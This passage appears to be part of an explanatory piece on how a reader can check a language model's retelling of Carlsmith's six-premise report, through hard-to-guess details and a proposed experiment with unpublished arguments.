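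The improved method checks three things that a reader could also check against Carlsmith's report: whether each premise is accurate, whether all six are present, and whether the model added any that Carlsmith didn't use, such as the orthogonality thesis. To be accurate, premise 3 must compare safe systems with dangerous ones, so "safe AI is hard to build" is not close enough. For each step, the reader can ask the model for the passage it came from and look it up.

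A reader without the source can best judge a model's retelling by details that nobody could deduce, such as the 40% probability for premise 3 or the $1 trillion threshold. If the model gets those right, that is good evidence that it has learned the report itself or an accurate account of it. Getting the same premise in ten separate conversations is much weaker evidence, since a model that was guessing the most plausible premise would also give the same one every time.

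A proper experiment would use arguments that no model could have seen in training. Researchers could ask two people who hold the same conclusion for different, unpublished reasons to write out their arguments. The researchers would then remove one premise from each argument and have a model fill both gaps, and each writer would judge whether the model had found the missing premise. Other models would be given only the shared conclusion and asked for the steps leading to it. If their steps matched the missing premises just as often, the model in the main test would have been supplying what most people would say, without any help from the rest of each argument.
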